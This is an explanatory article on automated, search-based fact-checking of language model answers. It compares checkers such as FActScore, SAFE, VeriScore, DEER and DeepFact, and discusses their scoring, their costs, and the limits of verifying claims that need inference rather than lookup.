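# What search-grounded claim checking can and cannot settle: claims that need inference rather than lookup

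## How a search-based claim checker works

A claim checker is a program that estimates how accurate a text is. It extracts the factual claims from the text, searches for evidence on each one, and labels each claim based on what it finds. Most current checkers target the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose long answers tend to mix true statements with false ones. The method works well when a web page states the claim. But long answers also contain estimates, conclusions that combine several sources, and claims about causes, and there may be no page that states these. How much a search can settle in such cases depends heavily on what the checker does at each step.

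Long answers are too expensive to check by hand. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about 4 dollars to check each short biography, because a text of 110 to 155 words contained 26 to 41 separate facts. People can also be misled. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants who researched a language model's long answers online grew more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Researchers now also use automatic verdicts to rank language models, and *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) suggests using them as a reward signal in training.

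An answer about the chip maker NVIDIA might contain the sentence "He founded it in California in 1993, and no company is more exciting." A language model first rewrites this as a claim that can stand alone, "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California", and leaves out the opinion. The program then submits the claim to a search engine. A second call to a language model compares the claim with the search results and returns a label such as "supported". This label means only that the search results support the claim, which could still be false. Once every claim has a label, the program computes a score from the label counts.

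### Three designs

FActScore set the pattern in 2023. It breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and the score is the share of them that Wikipedia supports. Min and colleagues chose atomic facts over sentences because a sentence often mixes supported and unsupported facts, as 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies did. When human annotators applied this method, ChatGPT scored 58% and PerplexityAI, which could use a search engine, scored 72%.

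Min and colleagues then automated the work. Their program retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge whether each fact is true or false. The best versions produced overall scores within two percentage points of the human score, but wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out in an overall score. The program was less reliable on individual facts, and when ChatGPT did the judging, most of the errors were accepting facts that Wikipedia did not support.

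Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the score. Whether the source supports a fact must be beyond debate, every fact counts equally, and the source must not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because that pairing comes reasonably close to meeting all three, and they warn that the method does not apply where facts are nuanced or debatable, or where texts in the source often conflict. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps these assumptions.

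Using one reference page per person can also miss facts that appear elsewhere. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is on the film's Wikipedia page but not on Flaherty's, so FActScore marks a correct fact as unsupported.

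SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search where FActScore used Wikipedia. FActScore could leave a fact in the form "His notable film credits include *The Game*" because the person's Wikipedia page was already specified, but a Google search for that sentence is nearly useless. SAFE therefore adds a revision step, in which a language model replaces vague references with names, and then a relevance check, which discards claims that have no bearing on the question. For each remaining claim, it writes a query and runs a search, five times by default, before assigning a label.

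Zhao and colleagues compared the designs on 786 atomic facts from biographies, using three annotators who could search the whole internet. FActScore agreed with the annotators' majority on 70% of the facts, and SAFE, which searches more widely, agreed on 84%. Their own checker, which tries Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search for any fact Wikipedia doesn't support, reached 89%. They attribute part of the gain over SAFE to duplicates and noise in SAFE's repeated searches, and part to Wikipedia pages giving more context than web snippets. These results cover only biographies, the kind of text for which FActScore's assumptions were chosen.

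The relevance check seems to have done more harm than good. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) ran SAFE's extraction on five texts and found that the check removed 11% of 211 claims, and that 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One of these relevant claims gave the construction dates of Castello Maniace in Sicily, in an answer to a question about beautifully decorated castles.

Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to filter claims earlier and by a different criterion. It extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the modifiers, such as time and place, that identify it in the real world. FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including jokes, advice and opinions, and then penalise the text for whatever no source supports. In text by GPT-4, VeriScore's extractor found about two verifiable claims per sentence of biography and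 0.03 per sentence of fiction.

VeriScore extracts claims from the text using a sliding window. The language model receives the current sentence, up to three sentences before it and one after it. For question answering, it also receives the question. With this context, the model can fill in names and dates as it extracts claims, so VeriScore doesn't need SAFE's separate revision step. Annotators who compared the two methods' lists of claims preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

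VeriScore runs one search per claim, using the claim itself as the query. Its evidence is the title, link and snippet of up to ten results. A snippet is the line or two of text that Google displays under a link, and the checker does not open the page behind it. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) describes a more persistent design, in which the language model summarises what it has found, notes what is missing and writes a new query, though the answers it checks are short.

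Designers of a claim checker choose how finely to split a text, and their choice affects the score. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports that FActScore's result changes with the method of splitting. In an example that Song and colleagues took from SAFE's output, one remark about Longwood House becomes four claims, which are that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. If claims are weighted equally, that remark counts four times. The extraction prompt in *TriQua* (2026) still calls for atomic facts, but it allows the model to add a qualifier for context, causality, sequence or provenance where the bare fact would be unclear.

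### From evidence to verdict

Song and colleagues apply their verdict rules to the parts of a claim. Their example, the NVIDIA claim, has three parts: that Huang founded the company, that this happened in 1993, and that it happened in California. Each search result may support a part, contradict it, or do neither. The results in the last column below are invented.

| Verdict | Rule | What the search might return |
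|---|---|---|
| Supported | Every part has at least one supporting result and no contradicting one | Founder, year and state all confirmed |
| Contradicted | At least one part has a contradicting result and no supporting one | The only founding year in the results is 1995 |
| Inconclusive, through silence | At least one part has neither a supporting nor a contradicting result | No result mentions where the founding took place |
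| Inconclusive, through conflict | At least one part has both | One result gives 1993 and another 1995 |

Taken literally, the rules overlap. If the results give only 1995 as the year and never mention California, the claim is both contradicted and inconclusive. This doesn't affect VeriScore's scores, because Song and colleagues, whose annotators seldom found an outright contradiction, merged everything other than "supported" into "unsupported". As a result, a false claim gets the same label as a true claim that ten snippets fail to mention or a claim on which the sources disagree.

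### From verdicts to a score

FActScore measures only precision, so a model can do well by writing very little. VeriScore uses a measure called F1@K, which it took over from SAFE and which also rewards quantity. Let T be the number of claims in an answer, S the number that the checker labels supported, and K a target number of claims. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

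where P is precision and R is recall, and the score is zero if S is zero. Song and colleagues set K separately for each type of text, at the median number of claims that the models' answers contained: 26 for biographies, for instance, and 11 for a collection of everyday chatbot requests. The score of a model is its average over many answers.

Suppose an answer contains 12 claims, the checker labels 9 of them supported, and K, the target number of supported claims, is 10. Precision is 9/12, or 0.75, and recall is 9/10, or 0.90. F1@K, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.82.

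Recall normally means the share of what an answer should have covered that it did cover. Nobody has a list of what should be covered, so F1@K instead sets a target number of supported claims, K, and any K supported claims give full recall. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she got back into the line of succession. A longer biography with the same omission could get a perfect score.

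The quota also favours longer answers, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. With a target of 10, an answer of three claims, all supported, scores 0.46, while an answer of thirty claims, half of them unsupported, scores 0.67. Rajendhran and colleagues' formula favours length even more, because it counts every claim towards recall, supported or not. Under that formula, the answer with 12 claims has full recall and scores 0.86.

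These quantities describe the text being checked. The checker also has its own precision, the share of the claims it labels supported that really are supported, and its own recall, the share of truly supported claims that it labels supported. Both limit how far a text's F1@K can be trusted.

### Speed and cost

Automation made checking possible at scale, but not cheap. According to Zhao and colleagues, SAFE takes about 28 minutes and 49 cents to check one answer if it handles the claims one at a time. Song and colleagues first built VeriScore on commercial language models and spent $1,038 on 400 answers, or about $2.60 each. That is not far below what Min and colleagues had paid people, although the answers were longer. Song and colleagues then trained smaller open models to extract and label the claims.

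Even so, checking an answer takes many steps. For a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, Rajendhran and colleagues count 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 searches, and 23 calls to the verification model. These 60 calls take roughly 100 seconds. Their alternative, VeriFastScore, uses each sentence of the answer as a search query before extracting any claims. It then gives the answer and all the retrieved snippets, about 186, to one fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters, which writes out the claims and their labels in a single pass. Rajendhran and colleagues report that this is 6.6 times faster, but their published mean times, 104.4 seconds for VeriScore and 23.0 for VeriFastScore, give a factor of about 4.5. The cost of searching falls from 1.7 cents per answer to about 1 cent.

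VeriFastScore loses some accuracy. It reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same label, gave a different label to 18% and missed 15%. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 for twelve language models, so it is better for ranking models than for deciding whether a particular sentence is right. These comparisons use VeriScore as the standard, so they don't reveal mistakes that both checkers make. When the first author checked 401 claims by hand, about 8.5% of the labels were wrong. In three quarters of those cases, VeriFastScore had marked a claim as supported without good evidence.

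### A tree one level deep

Claim checking is a simple case of factored evaluation, which judges an answer by splitting the judgment into subquestions, answering each with little context, and combining the results. A subquestion answered directly, without further splitting, is called a leaf question. In a claim checker, the root question is whether the text is accurate, and each leaf question, one level below, is whether the search results support one claim. The checker combines the verdicts by counting them. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes a more complex method for answering questions, in which a model writes subquestions, answers each in a separate context to try to reduce bias in its reasoning, and then writes further subquestions that build on those answers. The kind of claim checker described here instead extracts all the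 claims in advance and judges each one independently. This approach assumes that each leaf question is easier to judge than the whole text, which is plausible for a fact such as the year NVIDIA was founded. If an answer uses nine such facts to argue for a tenth statement, the checker treats that statement as one more leaf question and runs a search for it.

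## Claims that can be looked up and claims that must be inferred

Whether a search can settle that tenth statement depends on how the published evidence relates to it. A page may contain the statement word for word. The evidence may instead entail the statement, so that it cannot be false if the evidence is true. Or the evidence may only make the statement likely, so that it could be false even if all of the evidence is true.

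The table below gives an example of each case. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the solar power examples to explain its method for checking deep research reports, which are long, cited reports that AI agents write after searching and reading many sources. The other examples draw on claims and search results from VeriScore (Song and colleagues). Angular is a programming framework, and dependency injection is a programming technique.

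| How the evidence bears on the claim | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A source states it word for word | The Stanford Behavior Design Lab is a research organization | Wikipedia uses these words |
| A source states it in other words | Placing extra locomotives along a long train spreads the pulling force more evenly | A railway article explains that "DPUs" throughout a train distribute power more evenly |
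| One passage entails it | Multi-junction solar cells have exceeded 45% efficiency in the laboratory | A paper reports a laboratory efficiency of 46.2% |
| Several passages together entail it | Google Angular supports dependency injection | One passage describes dependency injection in Angular, and another says that Google maintains Angular |
| The evidence makes it probable | More efficient solar cells will reduce the land that solar farms need | The same report of 46.2% |

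A lookup claim appears in some accessible source, either outright or in paraphrase. An inference claim has to be reasoned from the evidence because no single source states it. The 45% claim falls between the two, but the inference from 46.2% is so small that Han and colleagues count the claim as supported. The claim about land requires much more inference, because the 46.2% was a laboratory result under concentrated light, and the size of solar farms also depends on whether anyone can make such cells cheaply and on how much electricity people want.

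A claim's place in the table depends on what people have published as well as on the claim itself. If an energy agency publishes a report saying that more efficient cells will reduce the land that solar farms need, that claim moves from the bottom row to the top, even though nothing about solar cells has changed. A checker that finds the report can then label the claim supported. For a claim like this, "supported" means that someone else has drawn the conclusion and put it online, perhaps by making the same inference that the checker could not make.

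Checkers also differ in how they can combine evidence. Under VeriScore's rules, one search result can confirm who founded a company and another can confirm the year, so VeriScore can handle claims that simply add facts together. DEER's verification prompt covers one web page at a time, and the test is whether that page states or clearly implies the claim. A claim that follows only from two pages together would presumably fail on each page.

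### How often search results settle a claim

Song and colleagues tested how well search results can settle claims, using 320 claims that GPT-4 had extracted from language models' answers. The answers included biographies, responses to history questions, and continuations of recent non-fiction books. Three annotators saw up to ten search results for each claim and decided what the results showed. All three judged the same 50 claims, and each judged another 90 alone.

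The annotators found 55% of the claims supported and only 2.8% contradicted. Another 40% were inconclusive because at least one part of the claim had no evidence either way, and 2.2% were inconclusive because the results conflicted. All three annotators gave the same verdict on 82% of the shared claims, so disagreement between them doesn't explain the large inconclusive group. Most search results neither supported nor contradicted the claim. Even the top result, which was the most useful, supported or contradicted its claim only 35.6% of the time.

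The 40% can't be read as the share of claims that need inference, because snippets are short and the missing evidence may have been further down the page. To check, Song and colleagues picked 15 inconclusive claims at random and tried to settle them by hand. Two were too vague to settle, including one about some archaeologists who unearthed Roman weapons near the Colosseum on a hot summer afternoon. Opening the full pages settled one, the Angular claim, because a notice at the bottom of the page named Google.

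Further Google searches on the other 12 turned up only weak evidence against one claim, that the chemical reactions in a battery slow down as it discharges. Even that evidence depended on whether "discharges" means starts to discharge or continues to discharge. So 11 of the 15 claims remained open after people had read the pages and searched again. The sample is small and dates from 2024, but it suggests that short snippets were not the main problem.

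Song and colleagues also examined 80 claims from GPT-4o's answers to everyday questions and its continuations of books. VeriScore had labelled half of them supported and half unsupported. The supported claims read like encyclopedia entries, and the snippets matched them in wording or meaning. One claim was that Indigenous women in Australia did not get full voting rights until much later, and a snippet gave the year as 1962, six decades after other Australian women.

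The search snippets didn't directly contradict any of the unsupported claims. Most often, they left out part of the claim or mentioned its parts without the link between them. Such claims also tend to be longer. FActScore's claims from biographies average 7 words, while claims from GPT-4's answers to everyday questions average 12, and shortening them often loses what they assert.

### Two claims that search could not settle

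One claim all three annotators judged was that winning the World Full-Contact Karate Championships in 1968 "solidified" Chuck Norris's standing among the world's best martial artists. It's easy to extract the shorter claims that Norris won the championships and that he had a reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A search could confirm both without settling whether the win solidified his reputation.

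The word "solidified" still has to be checked. It implies that Norris already had some reputation, that the reputation was firmer after the victory, and that the victory was the reason. Checking this would require accounts of his standing before and after the championships, and grounds for crediting this win rather than his other fights or his later fame. Splitting the sentence more finely doesn't help, because the checker has to verify the link between the parts. The three annotators each gave a different verdict. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a verifiable claim doesn't settle whether the sentence describes a single state or an event and two states.

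The other claim, one of the 80, was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. VeriScore labelled it unsupported because no snippet mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era. Song and colleagues searched extensively and found nothing for or against it.

This claim is more modest than the one about Norris because it does not involve influence, and one good record could prove it. If a diary described a mounted tiger on show in Osaka in 1820, the diary and the starting date of the Meiji era would together entail the claim. But a diarist in 1820 could not have mentioned the Meiji era, so a search using the claim as the query might well miss the diary. A shipping record of tiger skins arriving in Nagasaki would only make the claim more probable. If a museum curator had written the same sentence in an online catalogue, it would be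 a lookup claim.

In several of the other unsupported claims that Song and colleagues list, the verb expresses the inference, as "solidified" does. These include the claims that William Warham's patronage "reflects" the spread of Renaissance humanism in England and that the leadership of the American general George Marshall "ensured" that a manoeuvre in the Philippines went flawlessly. Others summarise too much for any single document to establish, such as the claim that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge.

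### Four meanings of "unsupported"

A claim that VeriScore labels unsupported may be false, as when a biography gives the wrong year of birth. It may also be true but not written down anywhere. Song and colleagues describe one unsupported claim as reasonable, namely that detailed interviews with patients and their contacts help establish timelines. People who trace infections may find this too obvious to state.

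The checker may also miss a claim that is true and published. For the claim about locomotives, the search returned the railway article, but VeriScore failed to match "additional locomotives" with "DPUs" (distributed power units). Finally, a claim may be too vague to judge, such as "Martha had passed away", which doesn't say which Martha.

The label "unsupported" covers all four cases, and a checker often can't tell them apart. Search results don't distinguish a true claim that nobody has published from a false one that nobody has denied. Song and colleagues conclude that it's hard to decide with their system whether an unsupported claim is a fabrication.

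How much harm this does depends on how often true claims come back unsupported. Let f be the share of claims that are false, and m the share of true claims that the checker fails to support. If, for simplicity, the checker never supports a false claim, then

$$\text{share of unsupported claims that are false} = \frac{f}{f + (1-f)\,m}$$

Biographies consist largely of birth dates, jobs and works, which reference pages record, so m should be low. Suppose a fifth of the claims are false and the checker misses 5% of the true ones. Then 83% of the unsupported claims are false, and treating "unsupported" as "false" is a tolerable approximation. In an analytical text, many true claims are conclusions that no page states, so m might be 50%. With the same share of false claims, only a third of the unsupported claims are false, so most of the penalties fall on true statements.

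The numbers above are invented, but VeriScore's results show how similar scores could hide such a difference. On average, it rated as supported 53.5% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies and 54.2% of the claims in its answers to history questions from an online forum. Invented details could account for most of the unsupported claims in the biographies, and unstated connections for many of those in the history answers, but the two percentages can't confirm or rule this out.

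*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes some of these cases. Its checker is an AI agent that can search and read web pages for up to 30 turns, and it labels each statement Right, Wrong or Unknown. In a test on 900 reports from nine commercial deep research systems, it labeled more statements Unknown than Wrong for every system. An average report from OpenAI's system had 46 checked statements, about 35 of them Right, 3 Wrong and 8 Unknown.

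The overall score is the share of all checked statements labelled Right, so an Unknown statement lowers it as much as a Wrong one. Perplexity's system scores 59% by this measure, but its average counts would give 80% if the Unknown statements were left out.

Wang and colleagues conclude that weakly grounded claims are a bigger risk in these reports than outright errors. They may be right, but they assume that the Unknown statements are weakly grounded, and some of those could be sound conclusions that no page states. Their comparison with human experts doesn't resolve this. The agent agreed with four experts on 73% of 80 statements, but they counted Wrong and Unknown as the same answer, so the result doesn't show whether the agent can tell them apart.

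### Cited, supported and true

Checking a claim can mean asking whether it appears on the cited page, whether the published literature supports it, or whether it is true. For a typical lookup claim, such as the year a company was founded, the three answers usually agree, so treating them as one question does little harm. The answers can differ if, for example, a paper reports an efficiency of 46.2% and several other laboratories later measure the same cells at 40%. A report that cites the paper for the higher figure describes its source correctly, but the literature as a whole doesn't support that figure. The literature can also be wrong, or not cover a claim that is true.

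DEER mainly checks whether the cited page supports the claim. Han and colleagues call the resulting percentage "Claim Factuality", although it measures agreement with the report's own sources. Only 62.5% of the claims they treat as verifiable have their own citation. For the rest, DEER looks for an earlier sentence the claim depends on and uses its citation. Han and colleagues estimate that this raises coverage to about 91%.

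The claim about solar farms and land gets its citation this way, from the earlier sentence about efficiency. The program treats a borrowed citation as a candidate and checks whether the page supports the claim. If the paper on efficiency doesn't discuss land, the verdict should be "not supported", which leaves open whether solar farms will need less land.

Wang and colleagues criticise citation checking because a page can support an incorrect claim. Their agent therefore searches the web for evidence on every statement it selects, whether or not the report gives a source. This comes closer to testing whether the literature supports the claim. However, "Right" still means only that the statement matches reliable public information, not that it is true. For a claim that must be inferred, there may be no public information to match.

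### Which claims a checker selects

VeriScore defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state with a time and place. Reference works record such events and states, so the definition favours lookup claims before any search takes place. The extraction prompt also has the language model focus on named entities and numbers and leave out hypotheticals.

One of the prompt's worked examples is about the basketball player Kevin Garnett, who spent over a decade with a team that had little success. The original sentence quotes his remark that "you can't get your youth back" and argues that NBA history might have been different if he had played elsewhere. The example extracts only the claim that Garnett said those words, which a search can confirm, and omits the argument. But the filter is far from complete, as the claims about Norris and the tigers show.

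The prompt in DeepResearchEval has a similar bias. It tells the agent to concentrate on statements about numbers, news, events, dates, locations or people, and not to verify every sentence. The reports from OpenAI's system averaged about 41,300 characters, so 46 checked statements is about one per 900 characters. For Google's Gemini system, it's about one per 600. Some of the unchecked text is headings and repetition, but it's also where a report would compare its findings and draw conclusions.

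DEER, by Han and colleagues, extracts more claims and sorts them into six types. It checks three of these against sources: claims with a citation, claims that rely on a citation in the same section, and claims that rely on one in an earlier section. It does not check summaries of the report's own content, claims that need no citation, or claims that need a source but have none. One of the paper's examples of the last type is that some new solar panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. Because DEER does not check it, this claim has no effect on Claim Factuality, but it lowers a separate measure, Evidence Coverage, which is the share of all claims that belong to the three checked types.

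The sorting is uncertain. The model that Han and colleagues chose for it has an F1 score of 0.68 on the six types and 0.79 on the simpler question of whether a claim needs checking. Its instructions are also unclear about conclusions. They list the author's own findings among the claims that need no citation, but then exclude a paper's conclusions and findings from that category.

Tests of checkers can have the same bias. Human annotators compared 100 of DEER's checkable claims with their sources and found 82 supported and only 5 not supported. To get more negative examples, Han and colleagues negated supported claims or changed their numbers. The checker was right about 88.5% of the time on the enlarged set. This shows that it usually detects claims that contradict their sources, but it's much weaker evidence about how it handles reasonable conclusions that the sources never state.

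It seems better to leave some inference claims out of a score than to misjudge them. Song and colleagues leave out jokes and advice so that a text doesn't lose points for what nobody could verify, and the same reasoning applies to these claims. Three people read the same search results about Norris and reached three different verdicts, so any single verdict would be close to arbitrary. Including such verdicts makes the score noisier and puts a writer who draws careful conclusions at a disadvantage against one who lists dates.

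A score based only on claims that can be looked up covers only part of the text. Suppose two reports on a housing subsidy cite the same twelve statistics, all of them correct. One concludes that the subsidy lowered rents, and the other that it raised them. If the checker extracts only the statistics, both reports have perfect precision, although at least one of the conclusions is wrong.

A separate quality judge might catch the wrong conclusion, depending on its instructions. In DeepResearchEval, a language model scores the depth and logic of each report, but its prompt forbids it to evaluate factual accuracy because another system does this. If the fact-checking agent also skips the conclusion about rents, nothing in the evaluation checks whether it is true. The evaluation by Han and colleagues leaves a smaller gap, because their judge scores whether claims follow from the facts and reasoning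 in the report. It also receives notes from domain experts on what a good report should contain.

DEER scores information integrity, which includes Claim Factuality and the quality of the sources, separately from analytical soundness, which covers calculation and reasoning. Giving GPT-5.2 web search raised its information integrity score from 2.11 to 5.57 out of 10, while its analytical soundness score fell from 6.21 to 6.05.

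## How much stronger search and reading can settle

SAFE and VeriScore judge a claim from search snippets, so they miss evidence deep inside a paper. Weak retrieval may be their main limit, in which case a program that searched more widely and read whole documents could settle most of the claims they leave open. Song and colleagues' manual follow-up suggested otherwise, but it covered only 15 claims.

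In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They built a benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, from sentences in deep research reports, and a checker, DeepFact-Eval, that reads whole documents. DeepFact-Eval beat the best snippet-based checker by about 25 points, so weak retrieval was probably a large part of the problem. It's less clear how much of the gain would carry over to claims that nobody has published.

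### What counts as supported

The test set contains 621 sentences from 15 reports in five fields, including public health, control theory and education. PhD students wrote research questions in their own specialities, and three deep research systems, including OpenAI's and Google's, wrote the reports. Most questions required comparing or combining several sources. A report can contain hundreds of checkable sentences, so Huang and colleagues sampled about 40 from each. They favoured sentences that were central to the report's argument or that an automatic checker had rejected, so the sample is probably harder to check than an average page.

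A checker must give one verdict on each whole sentence, read in the context of its report. A sentence counts as supported if sources support every factual claim in it, directly or by inference, and no equally credible source contradicts any part. Any inference must be transparent and valid, and the evidence must be enough to guarantee the claim.

Stronger search and reading can settle claims that one passage entails, or several passages together, but not claims that the evidence only makes likely, such as the claim that more efficient solar cells will reduce the land that solar farms need. Philosophers call the reasoning behind such claims ampliative inference, because the conclusion goes beyond the premises. Under Huang and colleagues' rules, a sentence that rests on weak or speculative reasoning is inconclusive.

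One report on construction scheduling stated that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, is the most promising approach for unpredictable environments. The expert marked this claim inconclusive because recent reviews praise the method but few studies compare it directly with alternatives. A checker that returns "unsupported" here gets full credit, even though it is still unknown whether reinforcement learning is the best approach. A high score on DeepFact-Bench therefore means that a checker describes the literature accurately, not that it can settle every claim.

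### How DeepFact-Eval reads

DeepFact-Eval first reads the whole report, not just the neighbouring sentences, to work out what the sentence being checked means. It then writes up to five search queries aimed at different parts of the literature, runs them on Google, and uses a smaller language model to summarise the documents.

A summary can leave out a detail that the sentence depends on, so the program writes follow-up questions for each document and extracts the answers. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can search and read once more. It then returns a verdict with a rationale that cites the documents.

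For example, DeepFact-Eval correctly handled the report's sentence that measures comparing an answer's wording with a reference answer become less applicable as answers grow longer. It split the sentence into two parts, that the measures are standard for short answers and that they suit long ones less well. For the second part, it found several papers in which the measures correlated only weakly with human judgments of long answers. A checker that compares wording would probably have struggled with this claim, because the support consists of experimental results from different papers.

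### What deeper reading gained

Huang and colleagues compared DeepFact-Eval with SAFE, VeriScore and two programs that control their own searches. *FIRE* (2024) describes one of these, which takes one claim at a time and either gives a verdict or, if the language model's confidence is low, writes a search query and tries again. Limiting searches this way cut search costs by a factor of 16.5 and model costs by a factor of 7.6, with slightly better accuracy. The other, GPT-Researcher, is an open-source agent that normally writes research reports.

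All the programs used the language model GPT-4.1, except in the last row below. The figures are percentages, and precision and recall refer to sentences labelled supported. Contradicted and inconclusive sentences both count as unsupported.

| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5 | 71.9 | 37.0 | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9 | 76.3 | 40.6 | Negligible |
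| FIRE | 58.5 | 69.2 | 58.3 | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1 | 66.7 | 98.9 | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4 | 85.7 | 88.2 | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2 | 87.9 | 91.9 | – |

To interpret the accuracy column, it helps to know what a program would score if it approved everything. Huang and colleagues deliberately put errors into 120 of the 621 sentences. Of the other 501, 27.0% were unsupported, which is about 135. That leaves 366 supported sentences:

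$$\frac{621 - 120 - 135}{621} = \frac{366}{621} \approx 0.59$$

A checker that always answered "supported" would therefore score about 59%, slightly more than any of the snippet-based checkers. GPT-Researcher scored higher, but it did not distinguish supported from unsupported sentences well. Its precision and recall imply that it approved nearly nine in ten sentences, including about 70% of the unsupported ones.

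The same arithmetic shows that almost all of DeepFact-Eval's advantage over SAFE came from recognising supported sentences that SAFE had rejected. SAFE recognised 40.6% of the 366 supported sentences, or about 149. With a precision of 76.3%, it must have approved about 195 sentences, including 46 of the 255 unsupported ones, or 18%. DeepFact-Eval approved 21% of the unsupported sentences with GPT-4.1 and 18% with GPT-5, so it was no better than SAFE at rejecting them. One would expect this pattern if the evidence was available but the snippets didn't show it.

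Part of the gap comes from the scoring, however. SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE judge atomic claims, and Huang and colleagues had to merge those verdicts into one per sentence. They counted a sentence as unsupported if any part failed. This follows from their definition, and it works if every verdict is correct, but errors accumulate. Suppose a supported sentence has three parts, and a checker recognises each with a probability of 75%. If its errors are independent, it approves the whole sentence only 42% of the time:

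$$0.75^3 \approx 0.42$$

That is close to SAFE's recall of 40.6%, so SAFE may have been right about individual claims much more often than the table suggests. The rule can also hide mistakes, because a checker that wrongly approves an unsupported part of a sentence will still reject the sentence if it rejects any other part. DeepFact-Eval gives one verdict per sentence, so it avoids both effects.

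### Whether better retrieval is enough

A larger search budget did not improve GPT-Researcher's accuracy, which went from 69.1% to 68.3%, but it raised the cost per sentence from 18 to 28 cents. Changing the language model inside DeepFact-Eval made a much bigger difference. Accuracy was 72.5% with the open model Qwen3-32B and 87.2% with GPT-5. The language model both writes the queries and judges the evidence, so this comparison doesn't separate judgment from retrieval, but it does show that a good search procedure still needs a capable language model.

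DeepFact-Eval made some of its mistakes after finding a relevant paper. It approved a sentence stating that some researchers propose training specialised models to score long texts, after finding a paper that attributes this proposal to an earlier one. The expert followed the reference and found that the earlier work had used existing models as judges. In another case, the program approved a sentence that called Natural Questions a multi-hop dataset, meaning that its questions require combining several facts. Most researchers treat it as single-hop. The program had checked the sentence's main point but overlooked the word "multi-hop".

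*DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) found something similar when it tested nine leading models on research questions that need many sources and long derivations. Retrieval failures made up only 12–14% of the errors, while over 70% came from deriving results incorrectly or expressing the wrong degree of confidence. These models were writing answers rather than checking them, but a checker faces some of the same difficulties when it must work out whether evidence supports a conclusion.

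In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) also studied systems that write reports, and directly tested the effect of access to documents. They looked for "smoothed" claims, which have some support but are stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. Two of the systems, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, had worked mostly from search results. The Luna system had opened 19% of the pages it cited, and the Sonnet 5 system had opened 2%.

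The researchers then had both models write the reports again with the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match each claim's strength to the evidence, or both. The table gives the percentage of conclusions that were smoothed enough to mislead.

| What the model received | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, as before | 29 | 61 |
| Web search and instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents | 23 | 51 |
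| Full documents and instructions | 12 | 25 |

Full documents helped only modestly until the model also had instructions for using them. The percentages are rough, because a language model did the scoring and a human annotator agreed with 62% of its judgments that a claim was misleading. Still, the pattern suggests that access to evidence is not the only obstacle. Smoothed claims are also hard for an ordinary claim checker to catch, because it can find real support for them.

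### Who decides what is correct

An accuracy of 87.2% means agreement with expert labels, so it matters how reliable the experts were. Huang and colleagues tested this with 143 hidden sentences with known labels. They had introduced an error into 120 of them, for example by changing a report's estimate of about one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The other 23 were supported sentences with an explicit citation and a narrow factual scope.

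Each expert was a PhD student who had published as first author in the field and chose the reports they felt most confident checking. Their pay depended partly on passing the hidden test. Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% of the hidden sentences correctly, although they reported high confidence. Someone who rejected every sentence would have scored 84%. The experts made 56 mistakes, and only 23 of the sentences were true, so they must have accepted an altered sentence at least 33 times.

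Most of these sentences didn't require difficult inference. Someone who found the right source and read it closely could have spotted the changed number. But checking a single hard claim can take hours, and Huang and colleagues saw attention fade over long sessions during a pilot. The result shows that careful lookup is hard for people at this scale, but not how well experts judge broad conclusions, because Huang and colleagues chose narrow supported sentences so that the answers would be certain.

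### Audit-then-score

Since the experts' labels were unreliable, Huang and colleagues allowed them to be revised. In their procedure, audit-then-score, an AI agent first checks every sentence. When its verdict differs from the current label, it submits the verdict with its evidence and reasoning. An auditor compares this with the existing rationale and changes the label only if the agent's case is stronger. The agent is then scored against the revised labels.

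The experts first audited SmolAgents, a general research agent that used GPT-4.1, then DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1, and then DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5. The experts' accuracy on the hidden sentences rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

The experts switched to the correct answer 80% of the time when they had been wrong and SmolAgents had been right, and they kept their correct answer 83% of the time when the agent had been wrong. After this round, they were more accurate than either they or the agent had been alone. But when both had been wrong, which happened on 11% of the hidden sentences, no expert found the correct answer. An audit helps people choose between two cases, but it may fail when neither case contains the right evidence.

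Huang and colleagues also had agents audit one another. The combined verdicts were more accurate than the audited agent's own, and it made little difference whether the stronger agent was the auditor or the one audited. They conclude that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does.

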